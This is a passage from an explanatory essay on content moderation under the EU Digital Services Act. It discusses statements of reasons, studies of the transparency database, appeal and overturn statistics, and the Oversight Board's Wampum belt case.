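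She could still object on three grounds. She could say that the platform got the facts wrong, because she threatened nobody. If the platform's rules make an exception for jokes and figures of speech, she could say that it broke its own rules. If the rules ban the saying outright because other people use it to frighten their neighbours, she could object to the rules. A statement of reasons helps with the first two objections. For the third, she can use it to find out which rule to challenge, but the platform doesn't have to defend that rule.

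### Millions of statements

All but the smallest online platforms must also send their statements to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Researchers can use it to study, on a large scale, how platforms apply Article 17.

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million statements from two months. Platforms used automated means to find and decide most cases, though X reported using none. TikTok made over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Differences this large suggest that platforms differed in what they counted or reported, as well as in how they enforced their rules.

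*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compared 353 million records from eight social media platforms with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X's records had the most problems. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's format gives platforms wide discretion over what they disclose.

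These studies cover the database's first months, and platforms may have improved their reporting since then. The database also doesn't include the posts, which is a more lasting problem. A researcher could learn that a platform had removed a text in Nadia's language as a threat, but not that the text was a joke about a roof. The database can therefore show how often platforms cite a rule, but not how often they apply it correctly. It also doesn't show whether users understood the statements they received.

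### What appeals reveal

Appeals come closer to showing whether removals were appropriate, because somebody looks at the post again. According to the European Commission, independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, decided in the user's favor in over three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions.

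Platforms could be wrong far less than half the time and still produce those figures. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly. Only 2,000 users appeal, including 1,000 whose posts were wrongly removed, and the reviewers decide every appeal correctly. They overturn 50% of the decisions they review, although only 5% of all removals were wrong. The other 4,000 wrongful removals stand because nobody appealed them.

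People who appeal probably also differ from those who don't. They may have more time, more confidence or a better command of the language the platform uses for complaints. If people from some cultures are less inclined to argue with a company, the record will contain fewer of the mistakes platforms make about them.

A reversal also doesn't show that the explanation helped. Nadia would have known that her post was harmless even if the platform had sent her no reasons. Appeals Centre Europe decided many of its early cases for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the post, so we can learn little from those reversals about either the removal or the statement of reasons.

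To separate these effects, a platform could randomly send some users a standard notice and others a detailed one that quoted the offending words and the rule. If the detailed notices worked, more users would appeal wrongful removals and fewer would appeal correct ones.

### The wampum belt

The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review decisions on Facebook and Instagram, publishes its full reasoning, so its cases show in more detail how a platform can miss local meaning. *Wampum belt* (2021) concerned a post by an artist who had made a wampum belt, a North American Indigenous art form that records stories in woven shells. The belt, titled "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", referred to the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. The title is a phrase associated with the policy of forcing Indigenous children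 to give up their culture.

No user had reported the post, but Meta's automated systems flagged it as possible hate speech the day after it appeared. A human reviewer agreed and removed it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer upheld the removal. Meta admitted its mistake and restored the post only after the board chose the case, and then took about a month to tell the artist.

The board overturned the original decision by applying Meta's own rules, which allowed people to quote hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness. It didn't need to decide between Indigenous norms and anyone else's. Read literally, the title was a call to kill members of an ethnic group, but someone who knew the history would understand it as an accusation against the people who had run the schools.

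The case predates the DSA, but a statement of reasons probably would not have prevented the second mistake. The artist had already written in the post that its sole purpose was to raise awareness of what had happened at Kamloops, and had explained what the images on the belt meant. The artist could have learned from a more detailed notice which words had caused the trouble, but it was the reviewers who needed to understand those words.
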